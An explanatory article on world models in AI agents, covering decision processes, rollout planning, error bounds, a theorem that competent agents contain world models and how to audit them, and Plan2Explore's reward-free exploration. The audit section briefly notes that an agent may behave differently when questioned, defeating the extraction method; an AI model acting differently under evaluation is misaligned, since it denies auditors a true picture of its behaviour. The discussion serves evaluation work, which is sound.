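# Persistent world models in AI agents: learning how an environment works before the tasks arrive

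## What a world model is and how agents use one

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes, both on its own and in response to an agent's actions. An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program that operates a website, or a person. The main reason to give an agent a world model is that it can then test an action in the model before taking it in the environment.

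A cook who has worked in the same kitchen for years has a world model, which is her knowledge of how the kitchen works. She knows that the left burner runs hot, that the oven takes 15 minutes to heat, and that running the kettle and the toaster together trips the fuse. This lets her predict that the milk is about to boil over, plan to turn on the oven before she starts chopping, and explain that the lights went out because someone made toast. The knowledge isn't tied to a particular dish, so she had it before tonight's orders came in and will use it again tomorrow. The same example illustrates the other terms used to describe an agent. What the cook sees, hears and smells at a given moment are her observations, and turning a knob or opening the fridge is an action. Her policy is the rule, mostly habit, that takes her from what she has observed to what she does next. If a critic scored every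 dinner out of ten, the score would be her reward.

An AI agent builds a persistent world model by learning how its environment works before it has any task there. It keeps the model and reuses it for one task after another.

### The decision process

The cook's situation is usually described as a partially observed Markov decision process, which Zhu (2026) uses as the basis for a general account of world models in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At every moment the environment is in some state, s, which is a complete description of the situation, including "every object, every position, every velocity" (World Labs, *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, 2026). The agent receives only an observation, which depends on the state but usually leaves out much of it (the cook cannot see inside a closed oven). The agent then chooses an action, a, the environment moves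 to a new state, s', the agent collects a reward, and the loop repeats.

The transition function, P(s'|s,a), gives the probability that the next state is s' if the agent does a in state s. It is the formal expression of "environment dynamics", and a world model is a learned approximation of it. If a pan of oil is on a high flame and the cook walks away, P assigns most of the probability to states in which the oil is smoking.

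"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Observations lack this property. A cook glancing at a closed oven can't tell whether it is hot without remembering having switched it on. An agent with a partial view therefore keeps a running estimate of the state. The classical method, which Zhu sets out, alternates between using P to predict the new state and correcting that prediction with the new observation. Many neural world models keep their estimate in a latent state, a compact internal summary, and predict how that summary will change instead of predicting raw images or text.

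The agent aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most of the theory discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

An agent starts in a new environment without P, and it can learn in two ways. In model-free learning, it adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how good each action is, directly from the rewards it collects, without building a predictor. In model-based learning, it learns an approximation of P from its experience and uses that to decide what to do.

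An early experiment in a very small maze showed how much difference this makes. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton put an agent on a 6-by-9 grid with barriers, where the only reward was a 1 for reaching the goal. After each real step, the agent took k imaginary steps in the model it was learning. With k = 0, it was a plain model-free learner, and each trip to the goal added only one more step to the route it had learned. With k = 100, it generally had the best route by its fourth trip. The extra imaginary steps required more computation but no more real experience. A table could hold every state of this maze, so the result shows that the mechanism works in a small environment but not how far it scales.

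### Predicting, planning and explaining

The basic use of a world model is prediction, and the other uses build on it. Given a state and an action, the model returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Repeatedly feeding the output back in with another action produces a rollout, a sequence of future states predicted without acting in the environment itself.

Planning by rollout then goes like this:

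1. Starting from the current estimate of the state, propose many candidate action sequences, say 500 sequences of ten actions each.
2. Run every sequence through the world model, one action at a time.
3. Score each rollout, either by adding up the predicted rewards or by measuring how close its last state comes to a goal.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence in the real environment, throw the rest of the plan away, observe what happened, and begin again.

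Engineers call this model predictive control. The task enters only at the third step, so an agent given a different goal needs a new scoring rule but can reuse the same model without learning anything more about the environment.

The drawback of planning with a world model is that the agent has to deliberate before every move. The agent can instead practise in the model by generating many rollouts, scoring them, and using ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy that can then act immediately. This requires a source of rewards during practice, such as a learned reward predictor, and the resulting policy is good for the tasks it practised. Planning therefore suits an agent whose goals change often, while practice suits one that must act fast. Many systems combine the two.

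An agent can use a world model to answer a "what if" question by starting a rollout from a situation that actually arose, but with an action it did not take. "Why" questions are harder because they require comparing rollouts. Suppose a smoke alarm went off during cooking. If the alarm stays silent when the evening is rerun with the extractor fan on, but still goes off when it is rerun with a different pan, the agent can conclude that the fan made the difference. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat such counterfactual reasoning as the mark of a "simulator", a level above a "predictor", which only gets one step right at a time.

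The method works only if the model responds correctly to interventions, and good forecasts do not guarantee that. Zhu notes that a model trained on video alone, with no record of who did what, averages over the actions people happened to take in the footage. It may forecast what happens in kitchens very well and still be unable to predict what would follow if the cook did something unusual. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) goes further in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, where it wants a world model to cover both what is happening and why, with prediction serving understanding. This standard is demanding because a rollout comparison can show which factor mattered without producing an explanation that people can read.

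### Learning the model before the tasks

The transition function P(s'|s,a) does not depend on the task. Running the kettle and the toaster together trips the fuse whether the cook is making soup or cake. An agent can therefore learn P through reward-free exploration, which means acting to find out how the environment works without pursuing a task score. *Plan2Explore active model building for self supervised visual reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2020) explains that a model-free agent exploring without a task can only remember behaviours it has practised, whereas an agent with a world model can work out the consequences of actions it has never tried.

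Exploration is worthwhile when the agent can reuse what it learns across many tasks, which requires the world model to persist. Suppose exploring takes 10,000 steps and cuts each later task from 1,200 steps to 200. After ten tasks, the agent has saved as many steps as it used to explore. Exploring would be wasteful if there were only one task, but the initial 10,000 steps would hardly matter over a thousand.

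A serious objection to learning a model before the tasks arrive is that an agent that does not know its tasks cannot know which details will matter, so it has to get everything right. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) formalize this requirement in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. A model that reproduces the distribution of whole trajectories under every policy gives correct values for every possible reward. They consider this standard infeasible in large environments and recommend accuracy in the places that policies of interest visit. Their example is a television showing static in the background. A model that omits the static is an inaccurate copy of the room but perfect for control, because the static never affects the reward. However, an agent must know the reward to know that it can ignore the static. An agent that explores before its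 tasks arrive must guess which details will matter, and much of the difference between methods in this field is in how well they let the agent guess.

A stored model can also become outdated if the environment changes. In another of Sutton's mazes, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. Of three agents with world models, only the one that received a bonus for retrying actions it hadn't taken in a long time found the shortcut. The other two kept taking the long way round because nothing in their experience contradicted their models. While the maze stayed the same, the bonus slightly reduced the reward that the first agent collected from it.

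As for where an agent keeps its model, there are three places.

- **Weights.** A neural network's parameters hold the model. This suits camera images and physical movement, which nobody knows how to write down as rules. A person cannot read the result, and further training can overwrite it.
- **Text.** An agent that runs on a language model can keep notes, such as "the export button appears only after you set a filter". The language model reads them back and does the predicting, with help from what its own weights already hold about websites in general. Notes are easy to check and correct, though the language model may misread or ignore them.
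- **Code.** The model is a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can test it against recorded experience. The trouble is writing one for an environment that does not follow crisp rules. Hand-written versions are old: *Business World Model* (2026) points to the planner that Fikes and Nilsson described in 1971, which stored each action with its preconditions and its effects.

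### How errors accumulate

No world model is exactly right, and each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and one wrong step makes all later steps wrong. The model would then get every step right in 82% of ten-step rollouts (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82), 36% of fifty-step rollouts, and 13% of hundred-step rollouts. To get every step right in 95% of fifty-step rollouts, it would have to cut its error rate per step from 2% to 0.1%.

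This way of counting makes every mistake fatal, and many mistakes are harmless. For decisions, what matters is the error in a policy's value, meaning the discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect. The standard bound on that error is the simulation lemma, which goes back to work on exploration by Kearns and Singh in 2002. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the model has them right. Let e be its transition error in total variation: the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states, in any state and for any action. Then for every policy, the value according to the model and the true value differ by at most

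γe / (1 − γ)²

In one step, the model misplaces at most e of the probability. At worst, this loses the whole value of the future, which is at most 1/(1 − γ) and is discounted by γ because it lies one step away, so the loss is at most γe/(1 − γ). The same can happen at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ) again, which is why the total bound contains the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that transition errors are much more dangerous than errors in the predicted reward, whose effect grows only in proportion to the effective horizon.

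For γ = 0.95 and e = 0.02, the bound is 7.6 out of a possible 20. So if a model is off by 2% per step, its estimate of a policy's value could be off by more than a third of the scale.

The simulation lemma's bound is somewhat too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr (2024) showed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The lemma adds another 2% of misplaced probability at every step, so over a long horizon the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr tracked the overlap between the true distribution over states and the model's. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − e)^t, which for fifty steps is the same 36% as before. Their bound is about 5.5 for the same numbers, and it can't be improved because they also constructed a case that reaches it. In the real environment of that case, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, for a total discounted value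 of 20. In the model, the agent has a 2% chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward, and the value falls to about 14.5. The gap between the two bounds grows with longer horizons. At γ = 0.99 the maximum value is 100, so the classical lemma's bound of 198 rules nothing out, while the tight bound is about 66.

In practice, an agent that adopts whichever policy looks best in its model may overrate that policy and also underrate the best one, so its loss can be up to twice the bound. The bound also requires e to hold everywhere, whereas developers measure average accuracy. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which an agent can then learn to visit repeatedly. Because of this problem, called model exploitation, the errors a planner encounters are not a random sample of the model's errors.

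The usual defence against compounding errors is to replan at every step. The agent in the numbered procedure above looks ten steps ahead but takes only the first step, where the model is right 98% of the time. It then observes what actually happened and starts the next rollout from there, so errors don't compound over fifty steps.

Replanning does not solve every problem. If the model makes a consistent error, the agent will repeat the same mistake each time it replans. If the first action is irreversible, a later correction cannot undo it. A partial observation corrects only part of the drift between the predicted and actual states. An agent that plans ten steps ahead will also miss a reward eleven steps away unless it estimates the value of the last state in the rollout.

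### Where the idea came from, and what the term now covers

In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. Neural network researchers took up the idea around 1990. In *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, Schmidhuber (1990) described a controller network that acts and a model network that predicts what the controller will perceive next, including reward signals. If the two learn at the same time, the model concentrates on situations the controller actually encounters, but the pair may get stuck, with the controller repeating "the same silly actions" and the model never seeing anything new. Alternatively, the model first learns from random interactions, and the controller starts learning only after the model's weights are fixed. Schmidhuber judged this sequential version, which learns the environment before the task,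 to be safer. Around the same time, Thrun, Möller and Linden planned by chaining copies of a learned model, one for each action in the plan, and Sutton's Dyna maze agents combined acting, model learning and planning in a single loop.

The modern revival dates from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving in a car-racing video game. One network learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action. Together the two networks had about 4.8 million parameters, and neither was trained on rewards. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller with 867 parameters, which took its inputs from the two networks and was the only part to learn from the score. It averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, above the 900 needed to solve the game. A controller of the same kind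 that used only the compression network averaged 632. In a second game, they trained a controller entirely on play simulated by the model, then ran it in the real game.

So nearly everything the driver needed was learned before any reward arrived. However, the experiment did not test reuse, since each model was used for one game with one goal. It also relied on random driving to reveal most of what can happen on a race track. Random actions would not reach the interesting parts of an environment if getting there took a long series of correct moves.

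Since then the term has spread well beyond agents. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that it still has no universally accepted definition and that people apply it to video generators that do not represent actions. *WorldFoundry* (2026) likewise finds no precise, shared foundation. World Labs, a company that builds such systems, sorts them by output: renderers produce pictures, simulators produce states, and planners produce actions. A renderer can produce a city that looks flawless from above but breaks down when somebody tries to drive through it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that sorting systems by output leaves open what the model inside should be.

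Definitions also differ on whether a world model must predict rewards. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the typical formal definition as three learned distributions, for transitions, observations and rewards. By that definition, a model learned before any task exists is incomplete because it has no rewards to predict. Most work on persistent world models leaves out the reward distribution until there is a task. The model still needs actions as input, because an agent choosing between two actions needs to know how their consequences differ.

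## A proof that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy determines an approximation of the environment's transition function, and anyone who can query the policy can work out that approximation. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. It can therefore apply to the many capable agents, including model-free learners, that have no separate world model. The result qualifies the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no such component because the world is its own best model.

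### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent observes the whole state.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which maps a goal and the history so far to an action. It is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

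The simplest goals are states to reach or actions to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. These can form sequences, which the agent must complete in order, and alternatives, of which the agent need complete only one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

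The main assumption is a regret bound. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy achieves some goal 80% of the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. This assumption concerns only the agent's competence. Older theorems in decision theory also attribute a world model to an agent based on its choices, but they require its preferences to be consistent, and the model may have nothing to do with the real environment.

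### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Suppose a robot works in a room where pressing a button opens a hatch 7 times in 10. An auditor wants to learn that number from the robot without watching anyone press the button. She offers the robot a choice of two goals, both of which require it to raise one arm and then press the button ten times. If it raises its left arm, the hatch must open at most k times, and if it raises its right arm, the hatch must open more than k times.

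The robot cannot affect how often the hatch opens, so its only real decision is which goal to pursue, and its first movement reveals that decision. The auditor can stop there and make the next offer with a different k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most k |
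| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most k |

An optimal agent switches at k = 7, the median number of openings in ten tries. The median is always within one of the number of tries times the probability, so the auditor divides 7 by 10 to estimate a probability of about 0.7. The published pseudocode first subtracts 0.5 from k, which gives 0.65, but the difference disappears as the number of tries grows. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state yields the whole transition function.

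An agent that is less than optimal can choose wrongly when the two chances are close. With δ = 0.5, the robot may pick either goal at k = 6 and at k = 7, so the switch may come at 6, 7 or 8. The theorem limits how far such mistakes can push the estimate. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for reaching and pressing the button and one for the outcome, and the opening arm movement adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. For the button, with δ = 0.1, the error bound is √(0.42/18), or about 0.15. A thousand tries make a goal of depth 2,001, and the bound falls to √(0.42/1,800), or about 0.015. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten therefore takes about a hundred times the depth. Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks faster when δ is small and n is large,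 in proportion to δ/√n plus 1/n.

Greater depth can make up for an agent's unreliability. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at depth 2,001 its choices would still determine the button's probability to within 0.046.

Under the theorem, an agent with a limited horizon can be ignorant of unlikely transitions, including some of the accidents that an auditor would most want it to foresee. Suppose that pressing the button starts a fire once in a thousand presses. The chance of no fire in 100 presses is about 90%, so an optimal agent facing offers that cover 100 presses always chooses "at most k fires", exactly as it would if fires were impossible.

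The theorem is also uninformative for n = 1, and a better proof would not change that. Richens and colleagues showed separately that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach at the very next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the room has two buttons that open the hatch equally often. Whatever the robot wants to happen next, either button is as good as the other, so it could always press the left one, whether both buttons worked 9 times in 10 or once in 10.

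### The experiment and a stronger version

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. With a goal depth of 100, the average error was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.032 for agents trained on 10,000. For the latter, increasing the depth from 10 to 100 halved the error, from 0.066 to 0.032, but increasing it to 600 only reduced the error to 0.031, presumably because the algorithm had already recovered all that could be learned from 10,000 steps.

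Each of these agents failed some goals completely, so δ equals 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The recovery still worked because the agents did well on average, which is encouraging for practical use. However, the agents were model-based. Each one estimated transition probabilities from its random steps and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can extract a model from an agent that has one. It did not include a model-free agent, which is the case where the theorem is surprising.

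*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, as many trained policies do, if δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, an agent could qualify by flipping a coin at every offer, because it would always succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser. For the button with δ = 0.1, it rises from 0.15 to 0.34 with ten tries, and from 0.015 to 0.020 with a thousand.

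The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually press the button the required number of times without noticing, so it only has to get the opening choice between "at most k" and "more than k" right. The goals also refer to the true states, which the agent can't see. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and that it might fail if slowness were penalized. Users of a real agent usually care about what they can observe and how long the agent takes, so what such an agent must learn under partial observability is still largely unknown.

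The most useful improvement is that the agent doesn't have to be as general. The original offers are enormous when written out, since "at most k openings in 100 tries" covers a vast number of possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes needs only offers with two sequences, each an unbroken streak. For example, the robot might choose between the hatch opening ten times in a row and staying shut three times in a row. If the hatch opens with a probability of 0.7, ten openings are slightly more likely than three failures (2.8% against 2.7%), but eleven openings are less likely (2.0%). An optimal agent therefore chooses ten openings over three failures but rejects eleven, which places the probability between 0.698 and 0.712. The simplified algorithm in the earlier experiment already used streaks like these, and Cifuentes proved that with them the error shrinks in proportion to log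 n/n.

### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a model, but they state that the agent may or may not plan with it. An agent could in principle be a lookup table. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 offers for each, a table of the right choices would have 200,000 entries, plus directions for getting from any state to any other, which is small enough to store on a phone. The algorithm would recover accurate probabilities from this table, even though the agent never simulates future steps.

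Filling in the table would still require knowing the transition probabilities. The theorem shows that learning such a policy takes at least as much information about the environment as learning the transition function, regardless of the training method or the form the result takes inside the agent. A table also becomes infeasible for the full set of goals, whose number grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that handled them all would very likely be computing its choices from something like a model, but this is an inference and not part of the proof.

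A sceptic could object that the result depends mostly on the choice of goals. Choosing between "at most seven openings" and "more than seven" is a bet on the button, and an agent that bets well must, unsurprisingly, know the odds. I think this is a fair description of the proof, but it leaves open whether ordinary tasks contain such bets. The maintenance robot's choice between attempting a repair and fetching an engineer is one example. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient, but nobody has shown that booking flights or fixing software reveals as much about an environment as the offers do.

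Even an agent that uses its model may be unable to explain much with it. If two things change in the same step, the transition function doesn't determine which caused the other, and an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which did. According to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, an agent does need that causal knowledge if it has to cope with changes to the environment itself.

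### Do real agents satisfy the bound?

Probably no real agent satisfies the bound for all goals of any great depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if a policy is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it violates the bound. Their proof covers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone. Such policies can't count how often the hatch has opened, so they are at a disadvantage with long sequences. Still, the agents in the experiment above failed some goals too, and people often find that an agent handles one kind of website well and fails on another.

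Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time instead of the whole environment. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its estimate of that transition must be close to the truth, however badly it does on other goals. At n = 100, their bound on the error is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original bound. The new bound is tighter only for reliable agents and moderate depths, because part of it depends on δ and does not shrink as n grows. For the button with δ = 0.1, the new bound never falls below 0.026, and the original bound is lower than that at depth 2,001.

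They also used a maze with 625 states to test whether certification predicts behaviour. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door. When a pen and paper were at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops.

### Good predictions without a coherent model

Two experiments are often taken as evidence that good performance doesn't imply a world model. In one, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They turned the rides into lists of turns and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn. The predicted turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the networks usually found the shortest route between two points. But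 when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Route-finding also broke down when the networks were forced to take detours.

They explain that a correct next step proves little about whether a network has a world model. Suppose Connect 4 were played on a board 1,000 rows high until the board was full. A program that picked one of the seven columns at random would have no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves would be legal, because columns are hardly ever full. A better test is whether the network allows the same onward journeys after two routes that end at the same intersection, and whether it distinguishes between routes that end at different intersections. The taxi networks did badly on this test.

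In the other experiment, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planetary positions. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search produced five different formulas from five samples of solar systems, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

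Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason using the board game Othello. They took a network that predicted moves and trained it to draw the board as well. It often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training on the next move does little to make a network distinguish between positions that allow the same moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the planetary result in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more alike than distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Without accurate distances, it could not derive an inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise during training so that errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the network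 received. With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly, but its predictions were worse than those of the network given 100.

So that network had learned a good model, but it was Kepler's rather than Newton's. An ellipse is enough to forecast an undisturbed orbit, but not to work out what happens after a rocket pushes the planet. The training data contained no pushes, so accurate prediction did not require the force. Reading a force out of a network's activity is also an easier test than having the network apply the law to new problems, so the reply does more to explain the original failure than to refute it.

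Neither experiment contradicts the theorem. The orbit network takes no actions and has no goals, so the theorem's assumptions about agents don't apply to it. The taxi networks come closer to meeting them, since they choose turns to reach a destination. But following familiar routes covers only a narrow set of goals, and the networks' trouble with detours suggests that they would not meet the regret bound on a wider set. When every action has only one possible outcome, as on a street map, P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero, so an agent that met the regret bound in Manhattan with any δ below 1 would contain a perfect map. The experiments do rule out the casual version of the argument, in which a system that performs well on familiar data must have understood how its environment works.

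### What an audit would cost

The extraction algorithm needs only the agent's choices, so an auditor could use it on an agent whose weights are secret. Interpretability methods, by contrast, need access to the network's internal activity and often have to be refitted when the agent changes. The algorithm can also reveal errors in the agent's model. If the agent acts competently according to an inaccurate model, the algorithm returns that model, and the auditor can see before deployment that the robot acts as if the button worked 9 times in 10. However, the algorithm misses anything that the agent has learned but fails to act on, for instance because it plans badly.

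The number of queries grows quickly with the number of states. If each offer involves 100 tries, trying every k takes up to 100 queries per transition, or 200,000 for the 20-state environment. A binary search, which halves the range of k each time, needs about 7 per transition, or 14,000 in all. A website has far more than 10,000 states, but even 10,000 states and 10 actions give a billion combinations of state, action and next state, which would take 7 billion queries with the binary search.

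The algorithm returns a number for any agent, including one that is incompetent or behaves differently when questioned, so the number cannot be trusted on its own. Lu and colleagues proved that for an agent that fails its goals, one can always construct a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour looks competent. The auditor must therefore check that the agent meets the regret bound. But the bound compares the agent with the best possible policy, and finding out how well that policy would do requires the probabilities she is trying to recover. Certifying a single transition similarly requires a trusted value of its true probability, from a simulator or from logged data.

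This kind of audit is most realistic for a few steps that everything else depends on. Lu and colleagues give logging in and submitting a checkout form as examples from web tasks. Auditing fifty such steps at 100 queries each would take 5,000 queries, and an auditor with a test copy of the website could measure the true probabilities herself.

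## Plan2Explore and Dreamer: exploring before any reward is given

The theorem implies that a broadly competent agent has a world model, but it does not specify how an agent should get one. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) described Plan2Explore, an agent that learns its model before it has any task. They tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of 20 tasks such as making a simulated cheetah run or swinging a pendulum upright. The agent saw only camera images of 64 by 64 pixels.

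### A model that predicts summaries of images

A colour image of that size contains 12,288 numbers, so predicting a sequence of images would be slow. Plan2Explore's model instead predicts a latent state, which has two parts.

- **A deterministic part.** A recurrent network computes it from the previous latent state and the last action. It carries forward what a single image does not show, such as the cheetah's speed.
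- **A random part.** The model draws it from a probability distribution, which covers whatever the past leaves open.

The model computes that distribution in two ways, using an encoder that takes the new image as input and a dynamics predictor that does not. The training loss penalizes the difference between the two distributions, so the predictor learns to predict the encoder's output. The loss also penalizes errors in the image that a decoder reconstructs from the latent state.

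These two penalties conflict. A latent state that never changed would be perfectly predictable, but the decoder could not reconstruct images from it. A state that recorded every pixel would allow perfect reconstruction but would be very hard to predict. Training balances the two penalties, and the agent can then produce thousands of rollouts in parallel without generating any images.

### Exploring where predictors disagree

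Alongside the world model, Plan2Explore trains five small networks. Each takes the latent state and an action and predicts the 1,024 numbers with which the encoder will describe the next image. The networks start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order, so their outputs differ in situations that the agent has rarely met. The variance of the five outputs is the agent's reward for exploring:

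D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

Here K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. Suppose the agent has only one number to predict and can choose between three things to look at.

| What the agent looks at | Five predictions | Disagreement | Squared error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untried lever (true result 0.7) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.04 |
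| A familiar wall (always 0.5) | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| A familiar lamp that is randomly on (1) or off (0) | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |

An agent that seeks prediction error will watch the lamp forever, because the lamp is random and the error never falls. Disagreement between networks does fall, because networks trained on squared error all converge on the lamp's average outcome, 0.5. Their predictions then match, even though each one is wrong every time, so an agent that seeks disagreement pulls the lever instead.

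The lamp attracts Plan2Explore at first. If each network had learned from its own 25 observations of the lamp, the variance between their predictions would be about 0.25/25, or 0.01. After 2,500 observations each, it would be about 0.0001. A more lasting weakness is that five similar networks can agree on the same wrong prediction. The measure also covers only average outcomes, so the agent would have little reason to investigate a dial that makes a gauge swing more widely around the same average.

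The agent trains its exploration policy on rollouts, with disagreement as the reward, so it can head for a place several steps away that it has never visited. Older curiosity methods calculate novelty only after the agent has arrived, so they reward it for returning to places that are no longer new. Plan2Explore's policy then acts in the real environment, the new experience is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak (2020) report in *Plan2Explore* that random actions left the simulated bodies close to where they started, while this procedure led to jumping, running and flipping.

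### Adding a task afterwards

Once exploration is over, the agent takes on a task in four steps:

1. A researcher supplies a reward function. For running backward, the reward is the cheetah's backward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1.
2. The agent uses this function to label all its recorded experience, and trains a small network to predict the reward from the latent state.
3. It trains a new policy on rollouts that start from recorded situations. A second network estimates the rewards that would follow after the end of each rollout.
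4. The policy performs the task in the real environment.

Training a policy on rollouts this way is usually called training in imagination. If the agent stops after these steps, the test is zero-shot, because it has never practised the task outside its model. In a few-shot test, the agent adds its attempts at the task to the data and repeats the steps.

The procedure requires a way to work out the reward for old recordings. The cheetah's speed can be read from the simulator, but for a robot with only camera footage, a person might have to label the recordings by hand. The recordings must also include some rewarded moments. If exploration never led to any, the reward network would be trained only on zeros.

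### What the tests found

In the zero-shot test, Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million steps. Sekar and colleagues compared it with an agent that sought prediction error, one that acted at random, and Dreamer, which received the task's rewards throughout its 3.5 million steps. The first two had the same kind of world model as Plan2Explore and learned tasks afterwards by the same method. The maximum score is 1,000.

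| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random | Dreamer, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah, run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopper, hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped, walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score without having seen a reward. Sekar and colleagues conclude that it almost matches Dreamer, which is true of about half the tasks. On the quadruped, it reached only 20% of Dreamer's score. It had the best score of the three reward-free agents on 10 of the 20 tasks, and random actions beat it on four. Its advantage was large where an agent must do something difficult, such as swinging up a pendulum, before anything interesting happens. Each result comes from only three training runs,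 so the smaller differences mean little.

In the few-shot test of eight tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 644 after 1 million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps of practice, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that spent all 1.15 million steps on the task. A version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded experience averaged 259, so much of the benefit came from planning further ahead to reach unfamiliar states.

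If four tasks used the same body and needed the same amount of practice, exploring once and then practicing each task would take 1.6 million steps in total, compared with 4.6 million for learning each task separately.

A further test with the cheetah showed that how well a model can be reused depends on the experience it was trained on. Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent to run forward, then used its model and data to train policies for running backward and for flipping in both directions. These policies did about as badly as those of an agent that had explored at random, even though the body and the physics were the same in every task. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

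### DreamerV3: one algorithm, many separate models

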